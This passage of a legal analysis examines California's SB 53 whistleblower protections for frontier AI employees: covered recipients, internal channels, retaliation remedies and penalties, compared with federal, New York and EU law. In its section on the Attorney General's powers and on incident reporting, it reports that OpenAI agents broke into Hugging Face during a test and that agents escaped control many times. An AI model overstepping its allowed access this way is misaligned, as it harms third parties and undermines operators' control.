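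Legislators can change the law, so they are a natural audience for reports of dangers that break no law, though they can't order a company to stop a release. Luskin notes that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports to members of Congress and congressional committees. Companies have some reason to be nervous about such reports, because politicians often benefit from publicising what they learn.

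The press can put pressure on a company very quickly. OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements within a week of Kelsey Piper's story, while the complaint to the SEC has had no known public outcome. But Piper was writing about contracts, and publishing those endangers nobody. Publishing a pathogen recipe would be dangerous, and an employee posting documents online might not remove it first, as a good newspaper would.

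### Whom employees can tell under SB 53

An early version of SB 53 dropped the Labor Commissioner, whom SB 1047 had included, and added federal authorities and colleagues who could investigate or fix the problem, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. The enacted Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who tells any of the following:

- the Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
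- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

She can choose freely among them, so she can go straight to the Attorney General without trying the company first.

The last item covers fewer colleagues than most employees would expect. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report a violation of law to any colleague with authority to investigate. If they report a danger that breaks no law, they are protected only if that colleague is also a covered employee. A human resources lawyer who handles complaints may have nothing to do with critical safety incidents, so an engineer who took her test results to him might not be protected.

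The section doesn't mention the board either. An employee could argue that directors have authority over everyone in the company, but an individual director usually can't give orders to staff.

Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, finds the outside recipients unclear as well. She asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The answer makes no practical difference, because the section also protects reports to federal authorities, which include the US Attorney General.

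Her doubt about whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority" is more serious, and LawAI shares it. SB 53 doesn't define the term. Courts must interpret the law liberally, but a company could point out that Sarbanes-Oxley names Congress and SB 53 does not. A cautious employee would write to a federal agency instead.

Luskin also objects that the law doesn't specify which agencies employees may report to. The broad wording protects an employee who picks the wrong agency but doesn't help them find the right one. There may not be a right one yet, since LawAI says no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

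Section 1102.5 allows reports of violations to go to more places, covering any government or law enforcement agency and any public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

| Recipient | Covered employee reports a legal but catastrophic danger | Any employee reports a violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Own manager | Protected | Protected |
| Colleague with authority to investigate | Protected if the colleague is also a covered employee | Protected |
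| Individual director | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| California Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| Federal agency | Protected | Protected |
| Member of Congress | Uncertain | Uncertain, except at an official inquiry |
| State legislator | Not protected | Uncertain, except at an official inquiry |
| Office of Emergency Services | Not protected | Protected |
| Journalist or the public | Not protected | Not protected |

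### No protection for going public

SB 53 departs most sharply from the Right to Warn letter on public disclosure, the last row of the table. The letter's fourth principle would have let employees publish confidential information about risks once other processes had failed. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

In the text of the law in AGORA, Section 1107.1 bans contracts that block reports to its four recipients, or that stop covered employees from making reports protected by Section 1102.5. Neither section lists the press. Some commentators have described broader protection than this text supports. Luskin writes that the law protects covered employees "who warn the public". In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), two whistleblower lawyers write that it stops companies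 from using confidentiality agreements to bar employees from speaking publicly. An employee who relied on either article could lose her job for giving an interview and have no claim.

Reporting to the state first would not solve the problem. Suppose the engineer writes to the Attorney General in March, hears nothing, and talks to a reporter in June. The company still can't punish her for the March report, but it can say it fired her for the interview.

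Leaving out the public is easy to defend when the evidence includes a pathogen recipe, but harder when it is a memo in which managers cancel a safety test, which would help the public and be useless to a criminal. It also leaves employees with no protected next step if every official recipient ignores them. California could have protected employees who went public after giving the Attorney General, say, 90 days to respond, provided they left out technical details that would help someone misuse a model. They might still misjudge which details were safe, but the risk would be much lower than under the letter's fourth principle.

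### The company's internal channel

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports, which works as follows:

1. A covered employee submits a report without giving her name. She must believe in good faith that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers.
2. Every month, the company updates her on its investigation and on anything it has done in response.
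3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
4. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

The employee may report anonymously, so the company needs a way to reply without knowing who she is, such as a website where she can log in with a case number. LawAI supports both the monthly updates, which help the employee decide whether to take her concern outside the company, and the quarterly ones, which let directors see whether the channel is working. Together they make it harder for one manager to suppress a report.

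They are slow, however. If the engineer submits her report on 10 January and the company plans to release the model on 1 February, her first update might arrive after the release. The directors could hear even later. A company that briefed them on 5 January and 30 June could claim to have done so once in each quarter, although they would have learned of her report more than five months after she submitted it. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and doesn't require the company to delay a release while it investigates. For anything urgent, she would do better to tell her manager or the Attorney General.

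The exception for an accused officer also gives limited protection, because it removes the company's duty to share the report with that officer but doesn't forbid sharing it. If the engineer accuses the chief executive of hiding test results, the company must still show her report to the other directors and may also show it to the chief executive.

LawAI expects companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, and SB 53 doesn't bar them from trying. If only four people have seen a test result, a report that quotes it has four possible authors. A company could make it harder to tell who wrote a report by opening the reporting channel to all its staff, but the law only requires it to open the channel to covered employees.

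SB 53 also does not define "reasonable". LawAI worries about channels run by a company's own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive an employee might want to report.

### Good faith and reasonable cause

Good faith is enough to use the internal channel, but protection from retaliation still takes reasonable cause.

Suppose an evaluator overhears a colleague say that a new model has produced a method for making a nerve agent, and she reports it through the channel. The colleague was describing a harmless practice task. The evaluator acted in good faith, so she was entitled to use the channel. But if the company identifies and fires her, a court could decide that one overheard remark did not give her reasonable cause, which would leave her with no claim under Section 1107.1.

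A low bar for internal reports is sensible because companies should want to hear about half-formed worries while they are easy to check. A higher bar for lawsuits is also reasonable, since they are expensive. But a mistaken internal report does a company very little harm, so the company hardly needs the freedom to fire someone who made one honestly. The legislature could remove that freedom by banning retaliation against anyone who uses the internal channel in good faith.

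Luskin objects to the reasonable cause test itself, arguing that requiring more than good faith departs from standard whistleblower law. That claim is too broad. Section 1102.5 uses the same test, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act also requires a reasonable belief, and LawAI describes the standard as friendly to whistleblowers. Her objection is much stronger as a criticism of the mismatch between the two tests.

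A company might also hire an outside firm to run its reporting channel. The person reading the reports would then be neither the employee's superior nor her colleague, and so not one of the four protected recipients. A court would probably treat the firm as standing in for a protected recipient, but the law's text could be read otherwise.

### A report to the Attorney General

SB 53 lets covered employees use a general whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already had to run, rather than creating the dedicated office for AI disclosures that Bullock and Arnold had proposed to the Working Group. The hotline statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7*, requires the Attorney General to refer calls to the appropriate government authority "for review and possible investigation". It was written for violations of law and of companies' duties to shareholders, investors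 and employees. The right authority for these is often obvious, and an unpaid overtime complaint, for example, can go to the Labor Commissioner. There is no equivalent authority for a report about an AI model that is dangerous but legal.

During the "initial review" of a call, the Attorney General and any agency that receives it must keep the information confidential, including the names of the caller and the employer. The statute doesn't define when this review ends or set a rule for afterwards. It also refers only to calls, so confidentiality may not cover an employee who sends her evidence by post.

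The Attorney General may then pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. That list omits the risk to the employee. The Attorney General can remove the employee's name before sending the report on, but SB 53 doesn't require it.

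Luskin says the law mentions confidentiality for covered employees only in connection with the Attorney General's annual report. That is true of SB 53's own wording, but she overlooks the hotline's confidentiality rule. The public records exemption for covered employees' reports also stops a company from using a records request to find out what its staff have said. Her broader point still holds, because neither provision promises employees that their names will stay secret.

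The exemption also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the state has ignored a warning, and the employee who gave the warning may not know either. A large frontier developer must update her every month, but SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to acknowledge her report, tell her what happened or reach a decision by any date. When a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, which OpenAI denied, the Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors have good reasons not to comment on investigations.

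Starting on 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised, aggregated summary of covered employees' reports each year. The summary covers only reports that the Attorney General has "reviewed", and SB 53 does not expressly require the Attorney General to review any. The number of reports may also be tiny because the law applies to so few companies, and legislators would learn very little from an entry such as "two reports about biological risk".

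### What the state can do about a legal danger

Suppose the engineer's company has been honest about its test results and never promised to hold back a model like hers. It releases the model, and she calls the hotline. LawAI says that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. The Attorney General could ask the company to reconsider, pass the report to legislators, or investigate whether the company has broken some other rule. Her report might help that investigation, for example by revealing that a published summary was misleading. But if the company has complied with the law, the state may have to pass a new one to intervene, which takes months at best.

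The Attorney General can also act against AI companies under laws other than SB 53. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and California sued OpenAI in November. The suit seeks civil penalties and changes to how the company operates, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If so, some employees probably knew about more than 50 incidents that the public did not, which is the kind of knowledge a hotline is supposed to collect. But the state sued four months after an attack on another company, so the case provides little evidence about whether it would act on a warning before any harm occurred.

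*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state AI laws require companies to report certain incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company has to keep. As a result, the test logs that would confirm an employee's report may be gone by the time the state follows up.

### The separate route for incidents

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have sent developers' incident reports to the Attorney General. The final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services instead. LawAI finds it unusual that employees' warnings about catastrophic risk go to a different office.

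Members of the public can also report incidents, through a confidential online portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. How California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape the law for years, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues.

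An employee who reports an incident through the public portal may not be protected if the company still has time to report it. Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that it lost control of a model and that someone was hurt, with no further danger expected. It has until 16 March to report the incident. If the employee tells the Office of Emergency Services on 10 March, the company hasn't yet missed its deadline, so Section 1102.5 may not protect her. Section 1107.1 doesn't cover her report because the office is not one of its four recipients. If the company still hasn't reported by 17 March, she can report the missed deadline with protection. She could do so sooner if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, because the company would have only 24 hours to alert an authority.

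What counts as an incident can also be unclear. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August 2026 that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI thought it was "far from clear" whether the attack had to be reported. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators. Also in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

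If OpenAI had stayed silent, an employee might have told the Office of Emergency Services that the company had missed its 15-day deadline. She could have been protected even if Snow was right about the threshold, because a reasonable belief can be mistaken. But she would have been relying on a court to find her reading of an unclear law reasonable.

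## Enforcing the protection: contracts, retaliation claims and penalties

The Working Group deliberately left contracts and enforcement out of its report. Legislators had to address both, because a company can retaliate against a whistleblower by firing her or by suing her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. SB 53 limits what those agreements can forbid and gives covered employees strong procedural rights in court, but it is vague about how much money they can win.

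### What a contract can still forbid

In a letter reproduced in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill's sponsors wrote that AI companies' non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements often limit "nearly all disclosures that are not explicitly protected by law". Section 1107.1, available on FindLaw, therefore forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Many employees signed their agreements before 2026. A company can leave those agreements in place, but the ban on enforcement means it can't use them against a protected report.

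SB 53 does not affect the rest of the agreement. Suppose the engineer who found the pathogen risk has promised not to disclose test results or criticise the company. She can send her results to the Attorney General and add that her managers were reckless. If she says the same things to a reporter or a friend at a rival company, SB 53 does not stop her employer from suing her.

The San Francisco Public Press points out that SB 53 doesn't mention clawbacks of equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements threatened. The general ban probably covers some of them. A clause that cancelled a covered employee's equity for writing to the Attorney General would do much to prevent the report, and carrying out the threat would be retaliation. A company could still write a clause that cancels equity for giving an interview. Exit agreements are also harder to judge, because the employee is covered when she signs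 but may not be after she leaves, and SB 53 doesn't specify which moment counts.

Covered employees are better protected than their colleagues when they disclose trade secrets. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secret information, according to the text on Justia. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, which is valuable because the best evidence of a danger in this industry is often secret. If a programmer protected only by section 1102.5 sent the Attorney General secret test results to prove a violation, the company could argue that it fired him for disclosing the secrets. Federal law might protect him from a trade secret lawsuit, but it would not get his job back.

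SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity, according to the text in AGORA. If a military contract forbade staff to discuss a project with state officials, the company could argue that the contract overrides an engineer's right to tell California's Attorney General. Reporting to a federal authority would be safer. This could affect quite a few people, since the Public Press reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all had partnerships with the Defense Department by July 2025.

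### Telling employees about their rights

A developer that relies on a displayed notice to tell covered employees about their rights must also give an equivalent notice to new covered employees and, periodically, to those who work remotely. A developer that instead sends written notices each year must make sure every covered employee acknowledges them.

In *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises employers to do both for all employees. That is more than the law requires, but it's good advice, because a company that notifies everyone doesn't have to decide who is covered. SB 53 sets no fine for failing to give notice. An employee would probably have to ask a court to order the company to give it.

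### A dismissal after six weeks

On 2 March the engineer emails her results to the Attorney General and copies in her manager. On 13 April the company fires her, saying that she missed two deadlines over the winter. She did miss them, but in March her manager had complained in a message to a colleague that the engineer was "making the launch political". If she is clearly a covered employee and had reasonable cause for her report, the dispute is about why the company fired her.

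#### Getting her job back before the trial

The engineer can ask a court for a temporary injunction as soon as she sues. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe the company violated Section 1107.1, which is easier than proving her whole case. The judge must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, so if three other evaluators saw her lose her job and decided to keep quiet about their own concerns, that would count in her favour even though they are not part of the lawsuit.

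SB 53 doesn't list what an injunction may require, but the obvious request for a fired employee is reinstatement until the case ends. The company could still discipline her for unrelated misconduct. If it also kept her away from sensitive tests, she would have to persuade the judge that this was retaliation too.

An appeal ordinarily pauses enforcement of the order under appeal, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's analyst explained. SB 53 removes that pause. If a judge reinstates the engineer in May and the company appeals in June, she keeps her job during the appeal. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, in *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, welcomed temporary injunctions as immediate protection during what could be a long case. These injunctions may well be the most useful part of the law for an employee, because retaliation cases can take years. D'Andre Lampkin, a Los Angeles sheriff's deputy, sued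 under Section 1102.5 in August 2017, and an appeal court ruled on his case in July 2025.

#### What she has to prove

At trial, the engineer must show by a "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that retaliation for her report was a "contributing factor" in her dismissal. "Contributing factor" is also a low bar, as a paint salesman's case shows.

Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's stores in Southern California. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours nobody had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and eventually ordered the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later it fired Lawson, who had been missing his sales targets.

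A federal court rejected Lawson's claim before trial because he could not show that his employer's stated reason for firing him, poor performance, was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (2022), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that this was the wrong test. Under Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, even if the employer had a genuine reason for the firing, the employee needs to show only that retaliation was also a factor, meaning something that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision".

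PPG objected that this would send too many meritless claims to trial. Kruger answered that employers can still raise a defence before trial, and that a company that dislikes the standard should take its complaint to the Legislature. The ruling left open whether PPG had retaliated. A federal appeal court sent the case back to be decided under the right test, according to the National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation*.

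SB 53 copies the test in Section 1102.6 almost word for word, so courts will probably apply it the same way. The engineer can therefore admit she missed the deadlines. Her manager's message and the six-week gap might be enough to show that her report also played a part.

The timing could help her even more. A court presumes retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected acts, although the employer can rebut this with evidence (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 98.6*, 2024). It's unclear whether a report under Section 1107.1 is one of those acts, because Section 98.6 names Chapter 5 of this part of the Labor Code and SB 53 put its protections in a new Chapter 5.1. But Section 98.6 also bans retaliation for exercising "any rights afforded them", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023) takes to mean any right under the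 Labor Code, so the engineer would have a respectable argument that the presumption covers her report. If she had also reported a violation of SB 53, she could sue under Section 1102.5 as well, and the presumption would apply to that claim because Section 1102.5 is in Chapter 5.

#### What the company has to prove

Once the engineer has shown that retaliation contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This standard requires a high probability, so a jury that thinks the company *probably* would have fired her should still find in her favour. If the company cites missed deadlines, it must show that it would have fired her for them, not just that it could have. It will struggle if two colleagues missed as many deadlines and kept their jobs. It will probably win if its managers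 had approved her dismissal on 20 February, before she reported anything.

A company that meets this burden wins outright, even if it also retaliated. Donald Ververka ran a state veterans home in Yountville and reported problems such as broken elevators and lack of heating. The state removed him, and a jury found that his reports had contributed to his removal but that his department would have recommended it anyway. In *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024), the California Court of Appeal denied him even a formal declaration that the department had broken the law. The judges worried that employers would otherwise be liable for stray remarks that had very little to do with the decision.

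Lampkin's jury reached a similar verdict. The trial judge still awarded him $400,000 for his lawyers, but the California Court of Appeal reversed the award in *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025), because a plaintiff who wins nothing has not brought a "successful action". SB 53's clause on attorney's fees also uses the phrase "successful action". A lawyer who hopes to be paid from such an award therefore has to consider the company's defence from the start, when the company still holds most of the evidence about its reasons. If the engineer loses, she may also have to pay the company's court costs, although SB 53 doesn't make her pay its lawyers.

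Some employees can take the cheaper route of complaining to the Labor Commissioner within a year, but only under the laws that the office enforces. The June 2026 list in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* includes Sections 98.6 and 1102.5 but not 1107.1. SB 53 mentions "administrative" proceedings, so its drafters may have expected an agency to hear these cases. Even if one does, employees may have a poor chance of winning. The state senator behind the 90-day presumption cited official figures showing that just over 90% of retaliation claims to the Labor Commissioner were dismissed. Those figures predate the presumption, and some of the claims were presumably weak.

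### What she could win

If the engineer reports only a danger that breaks no law, she has to rely mainly on Section 1107.1, which omits several of the protections in Section 1102.5.

| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing-factor test | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary injunction | Yes | Yes |
| Attorney's fees for a successful plaintiff | Yes | Yes |
| Damages | Not mentioned | Yes |
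| Penalty of up to $10,000, paid to the employee | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Presumption of retaliation within 90 days | Uncertain | Yes |
| Protection if the employer only suspects a report | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Protection for a relative who works for the employer | Not mentioned | Yes |

The last two rows could matter a lot. If the company fired the engineer on 1 March because it thought she was about to write to the Attorney General, Section 1107.1 might not help her, since she had not yet disclosed anything. LawAI worries about retaliation against relatives because spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI, so an employee may keep quiet to protect a partner's job.

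#### The $1 million penalty

SB 53's largest penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies when a large frontier developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a banned false statement, fails to report an incident, or violates its own framework. It does not apply to retaliation. Greenberg Traurig mentions the penalty alongside employees' right to sue, so a hurried reader could think it also covers firing a whistleblower.

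The Attorney General might still be able to seek the penalty if the company had promised in its framework not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns, because firing the engineer would then arguably break the framework. But this also gives a company's lawyers a reason to leave the promise out.

#### The $10,000 penalty

LawAI calls California's penalty for retaliation "meagre at $10,000 per violation". An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not be able to claim even that, because the penalty in Section 1102.5 is for violations of "this section" and Section 1107.1 has no equivalent. SB 53 lets employees combine its remedies with those in other laws, but that only helps if another law covers the same report. The employee could claim the separate $10,000 penalty in Section 98.6 if a court accepted her argument about "any rights", but otherwise her employer would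 face no penalty for firing her.

Before 2024, the Section 1102.5 penalty went to the state instead of the employee. The maximum was already $10,000 in the 2005 version of the code on Justia, so inflation has been reducing its real value for two decades.

#### Damages

Lawyers disagree about whether Section 1107.1 lets an employee sue for damages. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a lawsuit for an injunction and any other remedies existing law provides. Greenberg Traurig and LawAI say an employee can recover damages. Luskin notes that the section doesn't mention compensatory damages, punitive damages or back pay, and expects more litigation as a result.

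Damages are clearly available under Section 1102.5, and Kruger traced them to Section 1105. That section is also in the older chapter, so it may not apply to SB 53's new one. The engineer could also use the court-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy. Section 1107.1 is now a good statement of that policy, since it forbids the company to fire her for this report. Luskin wonders whether SB 53 preserves such claims. It probably does, because it adds its remedies to those under "all other laws of this state". It would be surprising if a court held that the company had illegally fired her but owed her no lost pay, but she can't be certain of recovering that pay when she decides whether to report.

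Suppose a whistleblower earned $500,000 a year in salary and equity, spends a year out of work, and then takes a job that pays $300,000. Over three years she loses $900,000, or 90 times the maximum penalty.

SB 53 says that lost equity value is not a loss of property. That clause is about which dangers and incidents the law covers and doesn't limit what a fired employee can claim, so it shouldn't prevent the engineer from seeking the value of shares she would have received. The Public Press reads the clause differently, suggesting that it would stop a whistleblower from recovering losses from a fall in the company's share price.

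### Whether a large company would be deterred

LawAI argues that a $10,000 fine won't deter a company with revenue of more than $500 million. This is right, because such a company takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes. But LawAI also accepts that a private lawsuit could deter it. If the engineer won $900,000 and her lawyers received $400,000, as Lampkin's lawyers briefly did, the total would be $1.3 million, which is still slightly less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer.

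So the money is unlikely to deter a company that badly wants to get rid of someone. An injunction is a bigger threat, because the company would have to take the engineer back publicly. A lawsuit could also force it to hand over internal messages about the launch, and its managers might fear that more than the damages.

Publicity is less reliable. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* warns developers that retaliation could damage their reputations and influence how regulators see them, and OpenAI backed down quickly once its exit agreements became public. But the Public Press cites a Washington Post report on Meta whistleblowers who went through years of unemployment and financial hardship despite extensive coverage. OpenAI lost little by reversing course, whereas a company that fires a whistleblower may think it has more to lose by admitting fault.

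The public may never hear about a case. Luskin notes that SB 53 allows arbitration agreements, under which an employee takes her claim to a private arbitrator instead of a jury. California has tried to stop employers from requiring these agreements, but the Department of Industrial Relations says a court order bars the Labor Commissioner from enforcing that ban against agreements covered by the Federal Arbitration Act. A company can also settle and ask for confidentiality.

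The critics are therefore right that the penalties are far too small, but they underrate the burden of proof and the injunctions, which substantially help a covered employee who has good evidence and a lawyer. The legislature could help her much more by stating that Section 1107.1 allows damages and by adding retaliation to the violations that carry penalties of up to $1 million.

### Why there is no reward

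Unlike the SEC, California doesn't pay people for reports under SB 53. If the engineer's report led to a $1 million penalty against the company for violating its own framework, she would receive none of it.

The best argument for a reward is that damages only help people who can prove retaliation. Other AI companies might decide not to hire the engineer, and she would probably never be able to prove why. A reward would give her something whatever happened to her career. But at the SEC's rates of 10 to 30 percent, a $1 million penalty would bring her between $100,000 and $300,000, well short of the $900,000 she might lose.

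Rewards could also attract weak reports from people hoping for a payout, which would add to the industry's fear that employees will abuse the law. And an employee who expects a share of a penalty has less reason to tell her manager about a problem while the company can still fix it.

A more basic difficulty is that a percentage reward requires a penalty. The state can't fine a company for a danger that breaks no law, so the engineer could earn a reward for reporting a late document but not for warning about the pathogen model. California could instead offer a fixed payment from public funds, but an official would then have to decide the value of a warning about a disaster that never happened.

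## Federal, New York and EU protection for the same employees

An employee of a frontier developer may have rights under laws other than California's. New York protects employees in every industry who report danger, and the European Union has applied its whistleblower rules to AI since August 2026. A bill in Congress would go further than SB 53 on most of the questions the Working Group raised, but Congress could also override SB 53.

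### What federal law offers now

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has written protections industry by industry, including for railways and food companies, according to LawAI's guide. It has not written one for AI, so an AI company employee has federal protection only if her report falls under a law written for another purpose.

Securities law is often the best fit if the company has misled investors. But the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. If the engineer told only her manager and the company fired her, she would have no claim under that act.

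In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body. In California, Section 1107.1 might have helped a member of the safety staff, but only if the risk was catastrophic.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

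Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever the size of the company or its models. It would therefore protect contract red-teamers and employees who report after resigning, whom SB 53 excludes or leaves in doubt. A developer could probably still stop using an outside testing firm whose staff had reported the developer, because the bill protects only individuals.

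The bill protects reports of:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI

There is no minimum number of deaths or list of weapons. An employee could report a model that helps a gang shut down hospitals or helps terrorists use ordinary explosives, neither of which SB 53 clearly covers. The security clause would also cover the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board.

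The danger clause's wording could leave early reports unprotected. If the engineer takes her test results to her manager an hour after getting them, the company could argue that it has not yet had time to respond, so there was no "failure" for her to report. A court might reject that argument, but Congress could avoid it by protecting reports of the danger itself.

The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. Federal trade secret immunity covers reports of suspected violations of law, so if an employee handed over secret test results about a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful. Congress would do well to extend the immunity to such disclosures when it passes the bill.

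The bill would protect an employee who reported to a superior, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member of Congress. It would also protect her if she told a colleague she reasonably believed could deal with the problem, even if she was mistaken. It does not cover reports to the press.

#### Procedure and remedies

An employee would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor, under procedures borrowed from the whistleblower law for airline workers. That law gives her 90 days to file and lets the department order the company to reinstate her while the case continues. The burdens of proof are much like SB 53's.

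If the department has not reached a final decision after 180 days, the employee can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. The bill sets generous time limits for these lawsuits, up to six years in some cases, but they appear to help only employees who first complained to the department on time.

Under the federal bill, an employee who wins would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The whistleblower in the earlier example, who lost $900,000 over three years, could recover $1.8 million if a court treated the whole loss as back pay. Under SB 53, she might not be able to recover any of it. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these claims into private arbitration, which SB 53 allows.

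#### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. Twenty-two groups, including Encode and The Signals Network, wrote to the committee's chair in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists no committee work on the bill.

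In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons sought faster passage by offering a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding that protection.

Neither version is known to have become law as of early December 2026. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Grassley could reintroduce his bill, but it would have to start the legislative process from the beginning.

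### New York

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, does not protect whistleblowers. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and most of its duties for developers, but none of its ten sections bans retaliation. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Earlier versions did include such a ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original act protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, and that amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed the whole section. Law firms and policy groups have since listed the lack of whistleblower protections as a difference from California. This is accurate about the RAISE Act but could easily mislead readers, because AI employees in New York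 do have some protection.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers AI company employees there. Since the legislature expanded it in 2021, it has protected any employee who reasonably believes that an employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety (Nixon Peabody, *New York expands protections for whistleblowers*, 2021). The same amendments extended protection to former employees and independent contractors (Bloomberg Law, *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors*, 2021).

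If the engineer worked in her company's New York office, Section 740 would probably protect her report about the pathogen model whatever her job title. It would also protect the billing programmer who read the same results. Both could report to many public bodies, including Congress and the state legislature.

The main drawback is that an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists exceptions, including a reasonable belief that a supervisor already knows about the problem and will not correct it. The engineer could use that exception because her managers had read her results and approved the release. Someone who distrusted her manager but had less evidence would risk losing protection if she skipped that step, whereas SB 53 would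 let her go straight to the Attorney General.

A New York employee has two years to sue. She can ask for her job back, lost pay and, if the company acted maliciously, punitive damages. The civil penalty is capped at $10,000, as in California.

Although the RAISE Act doesn't mention whistleblowers, it will make Section 740 more useful. From January 2027, a large frontier developer that breaks its published framework will violate New York law, and its employees can report the violation under Section 740. The Act also expressly preserves rights under existing law. New York employees therefore lost less than it seems when the state dropped the special whistleblower section, and they have broader protection for reports of danger than their colleagues in California.

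### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires each member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. The details depend on national law, so employees in Dublin and Berlin may have to follow different procedures.

The directive covers only breaches of law, whereas SB 53 also covers dangers as such. But the AI Act makes more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal than California law does. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks". A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. If the engineer's company released its pathogen model in Europe without adequate safeguards, she could argue that the release was a breach. California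 has no equivalent duty, so the same release could be legal there.

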